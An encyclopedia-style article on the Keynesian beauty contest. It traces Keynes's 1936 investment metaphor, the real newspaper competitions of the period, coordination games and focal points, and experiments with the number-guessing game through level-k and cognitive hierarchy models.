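# The Keynesian beauty contest: choosing what you expect others to choose

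## Keynes's newspaper competition, 1936

A Keynesian beauty contest is a game that rewards players for choosing what the other players choose, regardless of their own preferences. The name comes from the British economist John Maynard Keynes, who in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) compared professional investors to readers entering a newspaper competition. He wanted to explain why skilled traders spend so much effort guessing what other traders will do and so little estimating what companies are worth. Economists have since applied the idea to almost any situation in which people gain by agreeing with a group. When people are rewarded for agreeing, their answers may no longer reveal what they prefer or believe.

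In the competition Keynes describes, a newspaper prints a hundred photographs and competitors pick the six prettiest faces. The prize goes to the competitor whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A competitor's own taste therefore helps her win only as a clue to other people's tastes.

In a smaller version of the contest, there are three faces, A, B and C, and everyone who names the most-named face shares the prize. One competitor likes A best, but she expects 30% of the others to name A, 50% to name B and 20% to name C. If she is right, naming A wins her nothing, so she names B. She would still pick A if there were no prize for matching the others, but her entry doesn't show that preference.

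Suppose a hundred competitors all reason like this. 30 of them like A best, 50 like B and 20 like C, and everyone roughly knows these numbers. All hundred name B, so the newspaper announces a unanimous result even though half the competitors prefer another face. This distortion is fairly mild, since B was the favourite anyway. It is worse when the competitors' expectations are wrong. Suppose instead that 45 like A best, 35 like B and 20 like C, but everyone expects most of the others to name B, perhaps because B's photograph is at the top of the page. All hundred name B again and share the prize, and nobody finds out that A was the real favourite. Even a competitor who has learned the true numbers should name B if she thinks the others have not.

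Game theorists call a competitor's own opinion of the faces a first-order belief. Her belief about the others' opinions of the faces is a second-order belief, her belief about what they expect of one another is a third-order belief, and so on. Any belief about other people's beliefs is a higher-order belief.

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the newspaper writes privately to each competitor that B won last year, they all know it, but each may think she is the only one who does. If it prints the news above the entry form, each competitor also knows that the others must have read it, and B becomes a much safer pick.

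A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. With the 30/50/20 split, honest voting is not an equilibrium, because each of the 30 who like A would do better by switching to B. Everyone naming B is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to A alone would lose her share. Everyone naming A and everyone naming C are also equilibria, and the rules don't determine which of the three the players will reach.

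### From ignorance to convention

Keynes introduces the competition halfway through his chapter 12, "The State of Long-Term Expectation", after arguing that people know very little about the distant earnings of an investment. He writes that the basis for estimating what a railway, a copper mine or an Atlantic liner will earn ten years from now "amounts to little and sometimes to nothing". He adds that the people who seriously attempt such an estimate are often too few to govern the market price.

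Keynes thought this ignorance did less damage when the people who started businesses also owned them. They invested as much from temperament as from calculation, and could not easily withdraw their money. Stock exchanges changed this by repricing many investments every day. Keynes imagines a farmer who taps his barometer after breakfast, takes his capital out of farming between ten and eleven, and considers putting it back later in the week. A shareholder can do this, but the community as a whole cannot, because a railway stays where it is whoever holds the shares.

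Daily share prices also affect what people build. Building a new factory makes no sense if a similar one can be bought for less on the exchange, and promoters are tempted to spend extravagantly on a project if they can sell its shares at an immediate profit. So the average expectation of share dealers guides new investment, rather than what Keynes calls the "genuine expectations" of the people running the business.

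Since hardly anyone knows the long-run yield, Keynes says, the dealers rely on a convention to settle on a price. They treat the present market valuation as correct given what people know, and they assume that the existing state of affairs will continue unless there is a specific reason to expect a change. He adds that nobody really believes this. He also rejects the defence that an ignorant investor can treat errors in either direction as equally likely and so take the current price as a reasonable average, because assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance leads to absurdities.

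The convention gives investors a kind of safety. While it holds, an investor need worry only about news in the near future, and can sell before much has happened. Investments that are "fixed" for the community become "liquid" for the individual, who can readily turn them back into money.

The arrangement is fragile. More and more shares belong to people who have no special knowledge of the business, and temporary changes in profit have an absurdly large effect on prices. Keynes had heard that shares in American ice companies sold for more in summer, when profits were seasonally high, and he thought that a bank holiday might add several million pounds to the market value of the British railways. A valuation based on the mass psychology of ignorant people can also change violently, because nobody holds it with much conviction.

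### The share at 25

Professionals know more than the public and could profit by correcting its mistakes, but Keynes thinks they mostly try to foresee changes in the market's valuation a little before everyone else does. In his example, it is not sensible for investors to buy a share at 25 if they believe the market will value it at 20 in three months, even if they also believe its prospective yield justifies a value of 30.

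If she buys at 25 and sells in three months, she loses 5 on the share, even if she has judged its worth perfectly. If she means to keep it for life, she still does better to wait and pay 20 for what she thinks is worth 30. Keynes doesn't state this second case, but it follows from his figures. Either way, her forecast of other people's valuation decides what she does today. Keynes insists that this is sensible behaviour in a market organised for quick resale.

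Keynes is much harder on the financial doctrine behind such markets, which holds that investment institutions should concentrate on liquid securities. Holders cannot all sell at once, even though any one of them can sell to another. The contest does not need a foolish public, because professionals can play it among themselves. Keynes compares it to Snap, Old Maid and Musical Chairs, which people enjoy although they know that somebody will end up with the unwanted card or without a seat.

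Keynes then introduces the newspaper competition "to change the metaphor slightly", but the change is larger than he suggests. Players of Old Maid all know which card is bad and try to pass it on in time, whereas the competitors' own expectations determine which faces win.

Keynes divides the competitors' reasoning into degrees. At the first degree, a competitor picks the faces she finds prettiest. At the second, she picks those that average opinion genuinely finds prettiest. At the third, she tries to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". He believes that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees, but he offers no evidence.

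The first two degrees can lead to very different choices, even with real faces and a small crowd. *The beauty of the contest* (Lanteri and Novarese, 2008) reports an experiment in which 71 law students in Alessandria, Italy, voted for their three favourites among 36 portraits from a Miss World pageant. They then named the three portraits they thought had received the most votes, and correct answers gave them entry to a raffle for €15. On average they changed 1.75 of their three picks, so they did not assume that everyone shared their taste.

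The students' forecasts were good for the least popular portraits but poor for the most popular. Of the eighteen portraits that drew one vote or none in the second round, fifteen had also been among the least popular in the first. But Miss Curaçao, who had led the first round with 19 votes, got only 12 in the second. Miss Brazil and Miss Hungary had tied on 15, and in the second round Miss Brazil rose to 37 while Miss Hungary fell to 8. Lanteri and Novarese paid students for matching the first-round votes, which had already been cast, so the students had no reason to go beyond the second degree. Under Keynes's rules, they would have had to match the forecasts instead. With the same answers, Miss Brazil would have won easily, even though the students had given more of their own votes to Miss Curaçao.

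### The patient investor

Keynes expects his reader to object that a skilled investor who ignored the game, and kept buying on her best long-term forecasts, would surely make large profits from the players in the end. He grants that such people exist, and that it makes "a vast difference" to a market whether they or the game-players predominate. He then gives several reasons why the long-term investors may not.

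The first reason is that long-term forecasting is so hard that it is scarcely practicable. Anyone who tries it works longer, runs greater risks and, given equal intelligence, may make more disastrous mistakes than someone guessing at the crowd. Keynes adds that experience gives no clear evidence that the investment policy best for society is also the most profitable. Life is short, and people enjoy making money quickly and discount distant gains heavily. Professional investment is also intolerably boring to anyone without a taste for gambling, while those who have the taste must suffer for it.

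His remaining reasons concern money and employers. An investor who plans to hold through price swings needs larger reserves and cannot safely borrow as much, so she can invest less with the same capital. Where a committee, board or bank manages the funds, the long-term investor draws the most criticism, because her behaviour is bound to look eccentric. People attribute her successes to rashness and show little mercy for her short-run failures, which are very likely. Keynes concludes that, according to "worldly wisdom", it is better "to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

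Boredom and impatience are the weaker of these answers. They explain why most people will not try, but a rich and stubborn investor could ignore them. Debt and supervision are harder to escape, because they can ruin someone who is right. An investor who paid 25 with borrowed money, or who answers to a nervous board, may have to sell at 20 long before the share proves to be worth 30. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler writes in Chicago Booth's *Keynes's 'Beauty Contest'* that a portfolio manager's long run is typically no more than a few years, and often a few months. Buying an undervalued share works for such a manager only if other investors soon value it more highly.

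Keynes argues that patient investors may be too few, or have too little money, to set prices. He does not claim that they lose money, and his argument does not prove it. Whether they can set prices is an empirical question that economists did not study properly until decades later.

The objection also reveals a weakness in the comparison. A shareholder can collect dividends for thirty years even if no one agrees with her about the company, but whether a newspaper competitor wins depends on how the others vote.

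### Speculation and enterprise

Keynes uses "speculation" to mean forecasting the psychology of the market, and "enterprise" to mean forecasting what assets will yield over their whole life. He does not think speculation always predominates over enterprise, but he thinks the risk of this grows as investment markets become better organised. This conclusion is awkward because most people want a stock exchange to offer cheap, quick dealing.

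Keynes used New York as his example of excessive speculation. He had heard that when Wall Street was active, speculators made at least half of all purchases or sales intending to reverse them the same day. He thought London speculated less, and suspected that this was due less to English character than to high brokerage charges and a heavy transfer tax. He considered some speculation harmless as long as enterprise drove the market, but saw danger when enterprise became a "bubble on a whirlpool of speculation" and dealers' guesses about other dealers directed a country's capital.

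The remedy Keynes takes most seriously is a substantial tax on share transactions in the United States. He also toys with making the purchase of an investment permanent, "like marriage", which would force buyers to think only about long-term prospects. But he recognises that people put money into ventures they barely understand partly because they believe they can get it out again. If they couldn't, they might hoard or lend the money instead, and fewer factories would be built. The ability to sell shares therefore encourages the guessing game but also helps to finance real investment, and Keynes finds no satisfactory way to keep the investment without the guessing.

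The chapter becomes more moderate after the beauty contest paragraph. Keynes warns against concluding that everything depends on waves of irrational psychology, and says that long-term expectation is often steady. The returns on some assets are also less uncertain. A long lease makes the income from a building more predictable, and a public utility with a monopoly can charge enough to secure much of its return.

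### Was there a real competition?

Accounts differ on whether the competition was real and how it worked. Economics Network's *References for Keynesian Beauty Contest* reproduces two descriptions that place it in a London newspaper. In one, readers list the top five women, and in the other, they choose six faces and successful entrants go into a raffle. Thaler calls it "a common newspaper game" in his Chicago Booth essay, while other reference works call it fictional. Keynes himself wrote of "those newspaper competitions", in the plural, as if his readers would know the kind he meant.

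Keynes certainly knew one newspaper beauty competition in detail. His *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) discusses a 1911 court case over a Daily Express contest in which some 6,000 women sent in photographs in the hope of a theatrical engagement. *Chaplin v Hicks* (2021), a legal commentary on the case, describes the procedure. The theatre manager Seymour Hicks published 300 of the photographs, thirty for each of ten regions, and readers voted for the most attractive women in their own region. The top five in each region earned an audition, and Hicks would choose twelve of those fifty. A Miss Chaplin came first in her region, received her audition invitation too late, sued, and won £100.

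In the *Treatise*, Keynes was interested in whether anyone could put a number on her lost chance, given that it depended partly on Hicks's personal taste. He mentions no prize for readers who voted with the majority. The Express contest had photographs and ballots but apparently no such prize, which is essential to the 1936 comparison.

Other papers did have that rule. In 1920 the British film weekly Picture Show published *Result of the "Choosing the Stars" Competition*, which announced £500 in prizes for readers who had answered twenty questions, including "Who is the most beautiful film actress?" The first prize of £200 went to the most correct list, "as decided by the voting of all competitors". More than 70,000 people entered. Enid Drew of Croydon won with three errors, two entrants made four, and sixteen made five.

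Real competitors in Picture Show were far from the unanimity of the three-face example. Pearl White won "bravest film actress" with about 25,500 votes, roughly a third of the entries, and Mary Pickford needed only about 11,400 to come first as favourite actress. It is unclear from the totals whether a great many readers voted for the stars they liked despite the prize, or tried to guess the crowd's choice and guessed differently.

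The Spectator, a more highbrow weekly, ran similar contests about literature and history. In *The New Competition*, the editor asked for the eight foremost English poets and the four best living ones, and promised the prize to the entrant whose lists came nearest "to the popular verdicts". Another contest asked for the ten most popular characters in fiction. According to *The Result of the Competition* (1927), readers named 368 characters, 169 of whom received one vote each, and no entry matched the winning ten. The editor seems to have found it dull when entrants tried to guess the popular choice. After a contest on the seven greatest Victorians, *Report on the Competition* (1926) thanked those who had offered "defiantly personal judgments" even though this lost them their chance of winning.

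So Keynes probably did not invent the competition entirely, although none of these contests asked readers to choose six faces from a hundred photographs. He could have taken the faces from one kind of newspaper feature and the prize for matching from another, or he may equally have seen a contest that had both.

One organiser of the period planned to separate voting from forecasting. In *Imagining British Film Beauty*, the film historian Chris O'Rourke quotes a letter about a screen beauty contest that the film company Pathé ran with the Express newspapers in 1920. The public would vote for the women they saw on screen, and a separate prize would go to whoever most accurately forecast the order of the voting. A cinemagoer could then vote for her own favourite and use the forecast to guess how everyone else would vote. She would have had almost no reason to let the guess affect her vote, since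 one ballot could hardly change the result. O'Rourke reports that the winner, a Glasgow hairdresser called Phyllis Nadell, apparently finished more than 11,000 votes ahead of her nearest rival.

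## The contest as a coordination game, from 1960

Pathé planned to run a vote and a forecast side by side. In Keynes's competition, each entry serves as both, and a small game shows how this affects the role of the voter's own taste.

An odd number of players, n, each name A or B without consulting one another. A player earns 1 if she names the option that most players name, and 0 otherwise. If a_i is the vote of player i and m is the majority's choice, her payoff is:

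u_i = 1 if a_i = m, and u_i = 0 if a_i ≠ m.

This formula doesn't include the player's own taste, which helps her only as a clue to what the others like. If people's tastes tend to be alike, her liking A is weak evidence that A is popular with the others.

With three or more players, everyone naming A and everyone naming B are both Nash equilibria, as in the contest with three faces. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice and there are several equilibria. The equilibria on A and B are also uninformative, meaning that reports do not depend on what anyone prefers or has observed, so a group could name A unanimously even if every member prefers B.

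Some people would rather name their real favourite, even if they lose the prize for agreeing with others. Suppose naming her favourite is worth t to a player who likes B, and everyone else names A. She gets 1 if she names A and t if she names B, so she names A as long as t is less than 1. If the organiser offers a bigger prize for agreement, t must be higher for her to name B.

### Two possible populations

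In most votes, people do not know how popular each option is. Suppose that with probability 3/4, the players come from a population in which 80% prefer A to B. With probability 1/4, they come from one in which only 40% prefer A and most prefer B. Each player knows these odds and her own preference, but not the preferences of the others.

A player who likes B should take her own preference into account. The chance of being in the first population and liking B is 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the chance of being in the second and liking B is 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15. She therefore thinks the two populations are equally likely, so the chance that another person likes A is ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.6. For a player who likes A, the same calculation gives 0.74.

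| What the player knows | Chance that 80% like A | Chance that 40% like A | Chance that another person likes A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the starting odds | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| She likes A | 86% | 14% | 74% |
| She likes B | 50% | 50% | 60% |

The simplest prize to analyse is one for matching a single other player, drawn at random. If the others vote honestly, a player who likes B wins 60% of the time by naming A and 40% by naming B, so she names A. A player who likes A also names A. Honest voting is therefore not an equilibrium. Once the players who like B switch, the vote is unanimous for A, even in the population where 60% of people like B. The organiser's odds that A is the real favourite are still three to one after he counts the ballots, as they were before the vote, whereas honest ballots from a large crowd would have settled the question.

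A prize for siding with the majority pushes voters the same way, but less strongly as the crowd grows. In a group of three where the other two vote honestly, a player who likes B wins 80% of the time by naming A and 60% by naming B. These figures add up to more than 100% because her own vote can decide the majority. With 11 players, the chances are 68% and 43%. With 101, they are about 51% and 49%, because the majority in a large honest crowd almost always reflects the true population, and she thinks the two populations are equally likely.

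So in a very large contest, a slight dislike of lying could be enough to make her vote honestly, if she trusts the others to do the same. But it wouldn't take many defectors to change this. In the second population, 40% of people vote for A anyway. If more than a sixth of those who like B also vote for A, A wins there too, and anyone still naming B almost certainly loses the prize.

### When honest voting is an equilibrium

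In an honest equilibrium, every player reports a true preference or private signal. When the prize is for matching one random player and there are two options, such an equilibrium exists if both of these conditions hold:

P(another person likes A | I like A) ≥ ½

P(another person likes B | I like B) ≥ ½

With more than two options, each player must think that her own favourite is at least as common among the other players as any other option. If the prize goes to those in the majority, she must be at least as likely to be in the majority by naming her favourite as by naming anything else.

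The example fails the second condition because a player who likes B sees only a 40% chance that another person does. Liking B raised her estimate from 30%, but not enough to change her vote. From 2004 onwards, economists developed payment rules that reward this kind of shift, and some of them restore honest voting in this example.

Changing the starting odds can also make honest voting an equilibrium again. Suppose the two populations stay the same, but the one in which 80% like A has probability q. Honest voting is then an equilibrium whenever q is between 1/7 and 1/2. At q = 0.3, for example, a player who likes A believes there is a 58% chance that another person does too, and a player who likes B believes there is a 55% chance that another person likes B. If q rises above 1/2, players who like B start naming A, and if it falls below 1/7, players who like A start naming B.

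Matching prizes thus work when people are unsure enough about which option is popular that their own tastes can tip their forecasts, but fail when everyone starts out expecting the same winner. This seriously limits the use of such a vote to test whether a common expectation is wrong.

Even when the conditions hold, players may not vote honestly, because it is also an equilibrium for everyone to name A, or for everyone to name B, whatever the value of q. There is also a perverse equilibrium in which each player names the option she likes less. If the others all do this, she should too. Nobody would expect a real crowd to behave this way, but the payoffs do not rule it out. Something other than the payoffs must lead people to one equilibrium rather than another.

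### Focal points

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often converge on an option because it stands out to all of them. Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point. For example, a couple who lose each other in a department store will probably both think of some obvious place to meet. The husband cannot simply predict where his wife will go, because she will go wherever she predicts he will. They need a place that each expects the other to find obvious.

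Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on about forty people, a sample he called unscientific. When they had to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Asked to meet a stranger in New York City without having agreed on a place, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling had found his respondents in New Haven, Connecticut, which he thought might explain the choice of station. A focal point depends on who the players are and what they know about one another.

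One of Schelling's puzzles is almost exactly the majority game. Five candidates have received 29, 28, 19, 15 and 9 votes on a first ballot. On the second ballot, voters don't care who wins, but each earns a reward for voting with a majority, and everyone knows this. Of 22 respondents, 20 voted for Robinson, who had led by a single vote with 29 of the 100 votes. Schelling then tied Robinson and Jones at 28 each, expecting to show that people would fail to agree. Instead, 16 of 18 chose Jones, apparently because Jones came earlier in the list.

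An option also needs to be unique to work well. On one of Schelling's maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, all eleven people who chose the house met one another, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

### Primary, secondary and Schelling salience

Two people might both say "heads" for several reasons. The word may come to mind first, which gives it primary salience. A more strategic player may say it because she expects it to come to the other player's mind first, which gives it secondary salience for her. Or she may look for a rule that would lead them both to the same answer if both followed it, regardless of what either would have said unprompted. An option that such a rule picks out has Schelling salience.

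In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) compared 88 people who could answer questions however they liked with 90 who earned money for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. Four of the questions went as follows.

| Instruction | Most common free answer | Most common answer when matching paid | Share giving that answer freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name any flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) | 35% |
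| Write down any year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) | 7% |
| Write down any colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) | 33% |
| Write down any positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) | 4.5% |

Like the favourite in a beauty contest, roses were already the most common choice when people answered freely, and the reward for matching nearly doubled their share. With colours, blue led when people answered freely, but those rewarded for matching chose red about twice as often as blue. The most common matching answer was therefore not the colour people most often think of first.

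Secondary salience alone does not easily explain the number choices, because fewer than one person in twenty wrote 1 when choosing freely. But the rule "take the first one" singles out 1, and no equally obvious rule leads to 7. Similarly, 1990 was probably the most popular year because it was the current one.

A sharper test also asks people to guess what somebody else picked freely. If players rely on secondary salience, their guesses should resemble their choices when trying to match. Bardsley and colleagues ran such a test in 2010, and *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) reports some of the results. Dutch participants saw the names Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. 17% guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to match, apparently because it was the odd one out. English participants saw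 Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, and did not look for the odd one out. Paris was the guess of 51% and the matching choice of 61%.

Bardsley and colleagues took this as a sign of skill, since each group found a method that its members shared. Gneezy and Rottenstreich are more doubtful. They offered business students in San Diego $5 for choosing the same card as a partner from a set of three, and had the students shuffle their cards so that they couldn't coordinate by position. When the cards named two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64% chose Tianjin. Two students paired at random would have matched 47% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen cards at random.

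The researchers then replaced the obscure presidents with Abraham Lincoln and George Washington. The share choosing Tianjin fell to 22%, the rest split almost evenly between Lincoln and Washington, and the students matched hardly more often than chance. Yet when Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked another group to find the odd one out, 80% named Tianjin. Most of the students could have matched by choosing the odd one out, but the two famous names distracted them from that rule. When the researchers replaced Tianjin with Shanghai, which is also famous, the students split almost evenly among the three cards.

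In Keynes's competition, attractive or famous faces are likely to draw attention. The competitors can all pick one face if it is far more prominent than the others, but they may split if several faces are about equally prominent, even when a less striking feature of the page would have led them all to the same choice.

### When the equilibria pay differently

In the majority game, players earn the same whether everyone chooses A or everyone chooses B. Even if one of these outcomes paid everyone more, and so seemed the obvious focal point, players might not reach it. Experiments show that groups can fail to reach an equilibrium that all their members prefer.

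*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a whole number from 1 to 7 over repeated rounds. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times her own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any number was an equilibrium if the whole group chose it, and the equilibrium at 7 paid everyone the most.

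In the first round, 31% chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth, 72% were choosing 1, and the lowest choice was 1 in all seven groups. Students could end up there even if they understood the game. If a student thinks each of 14 others is 95% likely to choose 7, the chance that they all do is slightly under half. When van Huyck and colleagues had the same two people play together repeatedly, most pairs reached 7.

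Mistakes do much less damage in the majority game. If one voter in a hundred strays, only she loses her prize, so a habit of naming A can survive many mistakes. It can also survive many people realising that the group would prefer B, because none of them gains by switching until about half the others have switched.

Conflicts of interest also make coordination harder. Schelling varied his heads-or-tails puzzle so that one player would get $3 and the other $2 if both said heads, with the amounts reversed for tails. Most people in each role still said heads (16 of 22 and 15 of 22), although one role paid more for tails. Schelling emphasised that they did better than chance, but on his figures a random pair would have matched about 58% of the time, down from about 76% without the conflict.

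In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found that small differences between players' payoffs can make coordination much less likely. In one of their games, two players each chose X or Y and received $5 each if they matched. About three-quarters chose X, so a random pair would have matched 64% of the time. In another version, one player received $5 for matching on X and $5.10 for matching on Y, and the other received the reverse. The matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected if both had chosen at random.

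Most players chose the option that paid their partner more, so greed for ten cents cannot explain this. A player may expect her partner to go for the extra money and go along with it, but if both players do so, their choices don't match. The small difference in pay seems to have drawn their attention away from the label.

Members of a real committee or electorate usually have some stake in the result, so Schelling's cleanest examples probably overstate how easily they would agree. However, Crawford and colleagues had people match in pairs, while a majority prize does not require everyone to make the same choice. In a large crowd, even a modest lean towards X would make X win.

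### Faces and kittens

These experiments used coins, numbers and cities, and people may not coordinate as well on beauty. Lanteri and Novarese treated beauty as a possible focal point in an experiment with Miss World portraits. Students first voted for their favourites, then guessed which portraits had won. Lanteri and Novarese preferred real faces to the better-known laboratory contest, where players try to name a fraction of the average number, because that game tests calculation rather than taste.

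The guesses were only a little more concentrated than the votes. The four most popular portraits took 68 of the 174 votes in the first round, and the four most popular in the second took 82. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every portrait gets the same number of votes and approaches 1 when one portrait gets them all, rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The three portraits that led the first round fell from 53 votes to 44 in the second, while Miss Belarus rose from three to twelve.

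Lanteri and Novarese looked for a feature that might have guided the students, such as hair colour, region of origin or position on the page, and found none. They had used four different layouts, so choosing "the one in the top left corner" could not have helped. If the students had needed to match one another's guesses on a single printed page, they might well have used its layout, as Schelling's respondents used the order of the candidates.

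*Planet Money*, an economics programme from the American public radio network NPR, ran a larger but less careful test. It invited its audience to watch videos of a kitten, a slow loris and a baby polar bear, and randomly assigned participants to two groups (NPR, 2011). One group chose the animal they found cutest, and the other chose the animal they thought other participants were most likely to vote cutest.

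About 12,000 people took part. *Planet Money on Kittens, Keynes, and the Stock Market* (Lambert, 2011) gives the first group's votes as 50% for the kitten, 27% for the loris and 23% for the polar bear. In the guessing group, the kitten got 76% (4,517 votes), the loris 15% and the polar bear 10%, according to NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* (2011). If the two groups had similar tastes, at least a quarter of the guessers named the kitten while preferring another animal. One of them, Marla Wood from Colorado, told the programme that she found the loris cutest but chose the kitten because she thought everybody else would.

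The poll was informal, its participants had chosen to take part, and it offered no prize for a good guess, but random assignment makes the difference between the groups believable. Half the voters liked the kitten best and three-quarters of the guessers named it, so guessing increased the kitten's share but did not change the winner. NPR suggested that a stock market full of people like Marla could produce a huge kitten bubble even if nobody thought kittens were cute. That is possible in the majority game, but the poll could not show it, because the kitten was the favourite.

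Lambert, who had taken part and voted for the kitten, objected that the poll showed nothing about the stock market. The guessers set their own tastes aside because NPR had told them to, whereas Keynes's controversial claim was that investors do this without being told to. Lambert thought many people might have preferred the loris if they had real money to invest in cute animals, since a kitten soon becomes a gawky young cat and a loris keeps its enormous eyes.

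## The number-guessing game, from 1981

In the kitten poll, people set their own taste aside, but we can't tell from a vote for the kitten whether the voter stopped at Keynes's second degree of reasoning or went further. Economists mostly study such reasoning with the guessing game, or p-beauty contest, in which each further step leads to a different number. Each player names a number, usually from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to p times the average wins the prize. Everyone knows p, which is often two-thirds.

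### A tie-breaker in a puzzle magazine

In 1981, the French magazine Jeux et Stratégie ran a readers' competition with mathematical puzzles and problems from chess, bridge and go. Almost 15,000 people entered and 4,078 of them tied. The chief editor, Alain Ledoux, sent the tied readers a new set of puzzles, with a last question that would make another tie unlikely. Each reader had to name a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000,000, and the winner would be the one closest to two-thirds of the average. The average was 134,822,738.26, so the target was 89,881,825.51.

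On a scale from 0 to 100, these readers' guesses averaged about 13.5, much lower than those of most groups since. They had all just solved a series of puzzles, and each knew that the others had too.

The game theorist Hervé Moulin later used the game in a textbook to show what players can work out if each knows the others are rational. The economist Rosemarie Nagel learned of it in a class taught by Roger Guesnerie and tested it in the laboratory for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). In *Inspired and inspiring*, Nagel, Bühren and Frank (2016) give Moulin a central role in the game's discovery. Economists had forgotten Ledoux until he happened to enter an online version for chess players, along with more than 6,000 others, as the same three economists recount in *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest* (2012).

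### Why only zero survives

If p is two-thirds, the target is two-thirds of the average. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7. Whatever the others do, a player who names 80 would do at least as well by naming 66.7, and sometimes better. Game theorists say that 66.7 weakly dominates 80. For the same reason, a rational player can rule out every number above 66.7.

If she believes that the others are rational too, she expects them to cross out the same numbers. Then the average cannot exceed 66.7 and the target cannot exceed 44.4, so she can cross out everything above 44.4. After n rounds of this, the highest number left is:

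100 × pⁿ

With p = 2/3, the limit falls to 66.7, 44.4, 29.6, 19.8 and so on, and drops below 1 in the twelfth round. Only zero is never eliminated. Each round requires another layer of belief. To cross out the numbers above 44.4, a player must believe that the others are rational. To cross out those above 29.6, she must also believe that they believe this of one another. She reaches zero only if everyone's rationality is common knowledge.

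Nagel gives a shorter proof that no other number can be an equilibrium. Suppose the highest number anyone names is 40. Two-thirds of the average is then well below 40, so the player who named it could improve her chances by going lower. The same is true of any highest number except zero. (If players may name only whole numbers, everyone naming 1 is an equilibrium too.)

This undercutting stops when p is 1, which is Keynes's case. If everyone names 40, the average is 40 and every player is exactly on target. With more than two players, any number is an equilibrium if they all choose it, and assuming that players are rational doesn't rule out any number. When p is above 1, players want to be above the average. With p = 4/3, a group that all named 40 would have a target of 53.3, and a player who went slightly higher would win. If the group is large enough, the only equilibria are everyone choosing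 0 and everyone choosing 100.

Nagel left p = 1 out of her experiment because players' choices would not show how far they had reasoned. Suppose a player thinks the others will choose at random and average 50. Her best reply is about p times 50, which counts as one step of reasoning. If she expects the others to take that step, she takes a second, and so on.

| p | Equilibria | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
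| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | Everyone at 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 2/3 | Everyone at 0 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| 1 | Everyone at any one number | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4/3 | Everyone at 0, or everyone at 100 | 66.7 | 88.9 | 100 |

With p = 1, someone who takes one step and someone who takes ten both name 50, so an experimenter can't tell them apart.

### Nagel's experiment

Nagel ran three sessions with p = 1/2, four with p = 2/3 and three with p = 4/3. In each session, 15 to 18 people sat far apart in a large classroom and played four rounds. After every round she wrote all the numbers, the average and the target on the blackboard. The winner of each round earned 20 DM (about $13), which players split if they tied, and everyone received 5 DM for turning up.

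In the first round, the average guess was 27.05 with p = 1/2 and 36.73 with p = 2/3. Nobody in these sessions chose zero, and only 6% chose a number below 10. A player who had worked out the equilibrium and chosen zero would have lost, because the targets were about 13.5 and 25.

For both values of p, almost half the guesses clustered around one or two steps from 50, with few in between. With p = 2/3, the clusters ran from 30 to 37 and from 20 to 25. Only 6 to 10% of players went three steps or further. A quarter or more went about two steps, which was roughly the best choice given the other guesses, though far from the equilibrium.

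The argument for zero begins at 100 and works down. If players had followed it only partway, they would have chosen 67, 44 or 30 when p was 2/3. Nagel concluded that 100 was not a plausible starting point for most of them. They seem to have imagined a typical guess and chosen their own number in response.

Over the four rounds, the guesses moved towards equilibrium. With p = 2/3, the median in each session began between 28 and 35 and ended between 3 and 10. With p = 1/2, more than half of the players guessed below 1 by the last round, although only 3 of 48 chose zero. With p = 4/3, the guesses rose, and 68% of players finished at 100.

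Nagel found little sign that the players were learning to think further ahead. Measured from the previous round's average, the most common depth stayed at two steps. If the last average was 36, two steps lead to 16, and if the next average is 16, two steps lead to 7. So the numbers can fall quickly even if people reason no more deeply than before. Nagel thought a simple learning rule fitted better, in which players who had guessed too high cut their number more sharply the next time, and players who had guessed too low cut it less. About 73% of the changes were in the direction this rule predicts.

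### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Nagel's steps became the basis of a general model called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses naively, and economists usually assume her guess in this game averages 50. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and chooses the best response to that. A level-2 player assumes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Every player above level 0 therefore thinks she is exactly one step ahead of all the others.

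In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a less extreme version, the cognitive hierarchy model. A player in this model knows the relative proportions of players at each level below her, but she still assumes that no one reasons as far as she does.

Suppose p is 2/3, the players divide into levels as in the table below, and every level-0 player names 50. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a level-2 player assumes there is one level-0 player for every two level-1 players. She therefore expects an average of 38.9 and names two-thirds of that, 25.9.

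| | Share of players | Guess under level-k | Guess under cognitive hierarchy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 0 | 20% | 50 | 50 |
| Level 1 | 40% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Level 2 | 30% | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| Level 3 | 10% | 14.8 | 23.0 |
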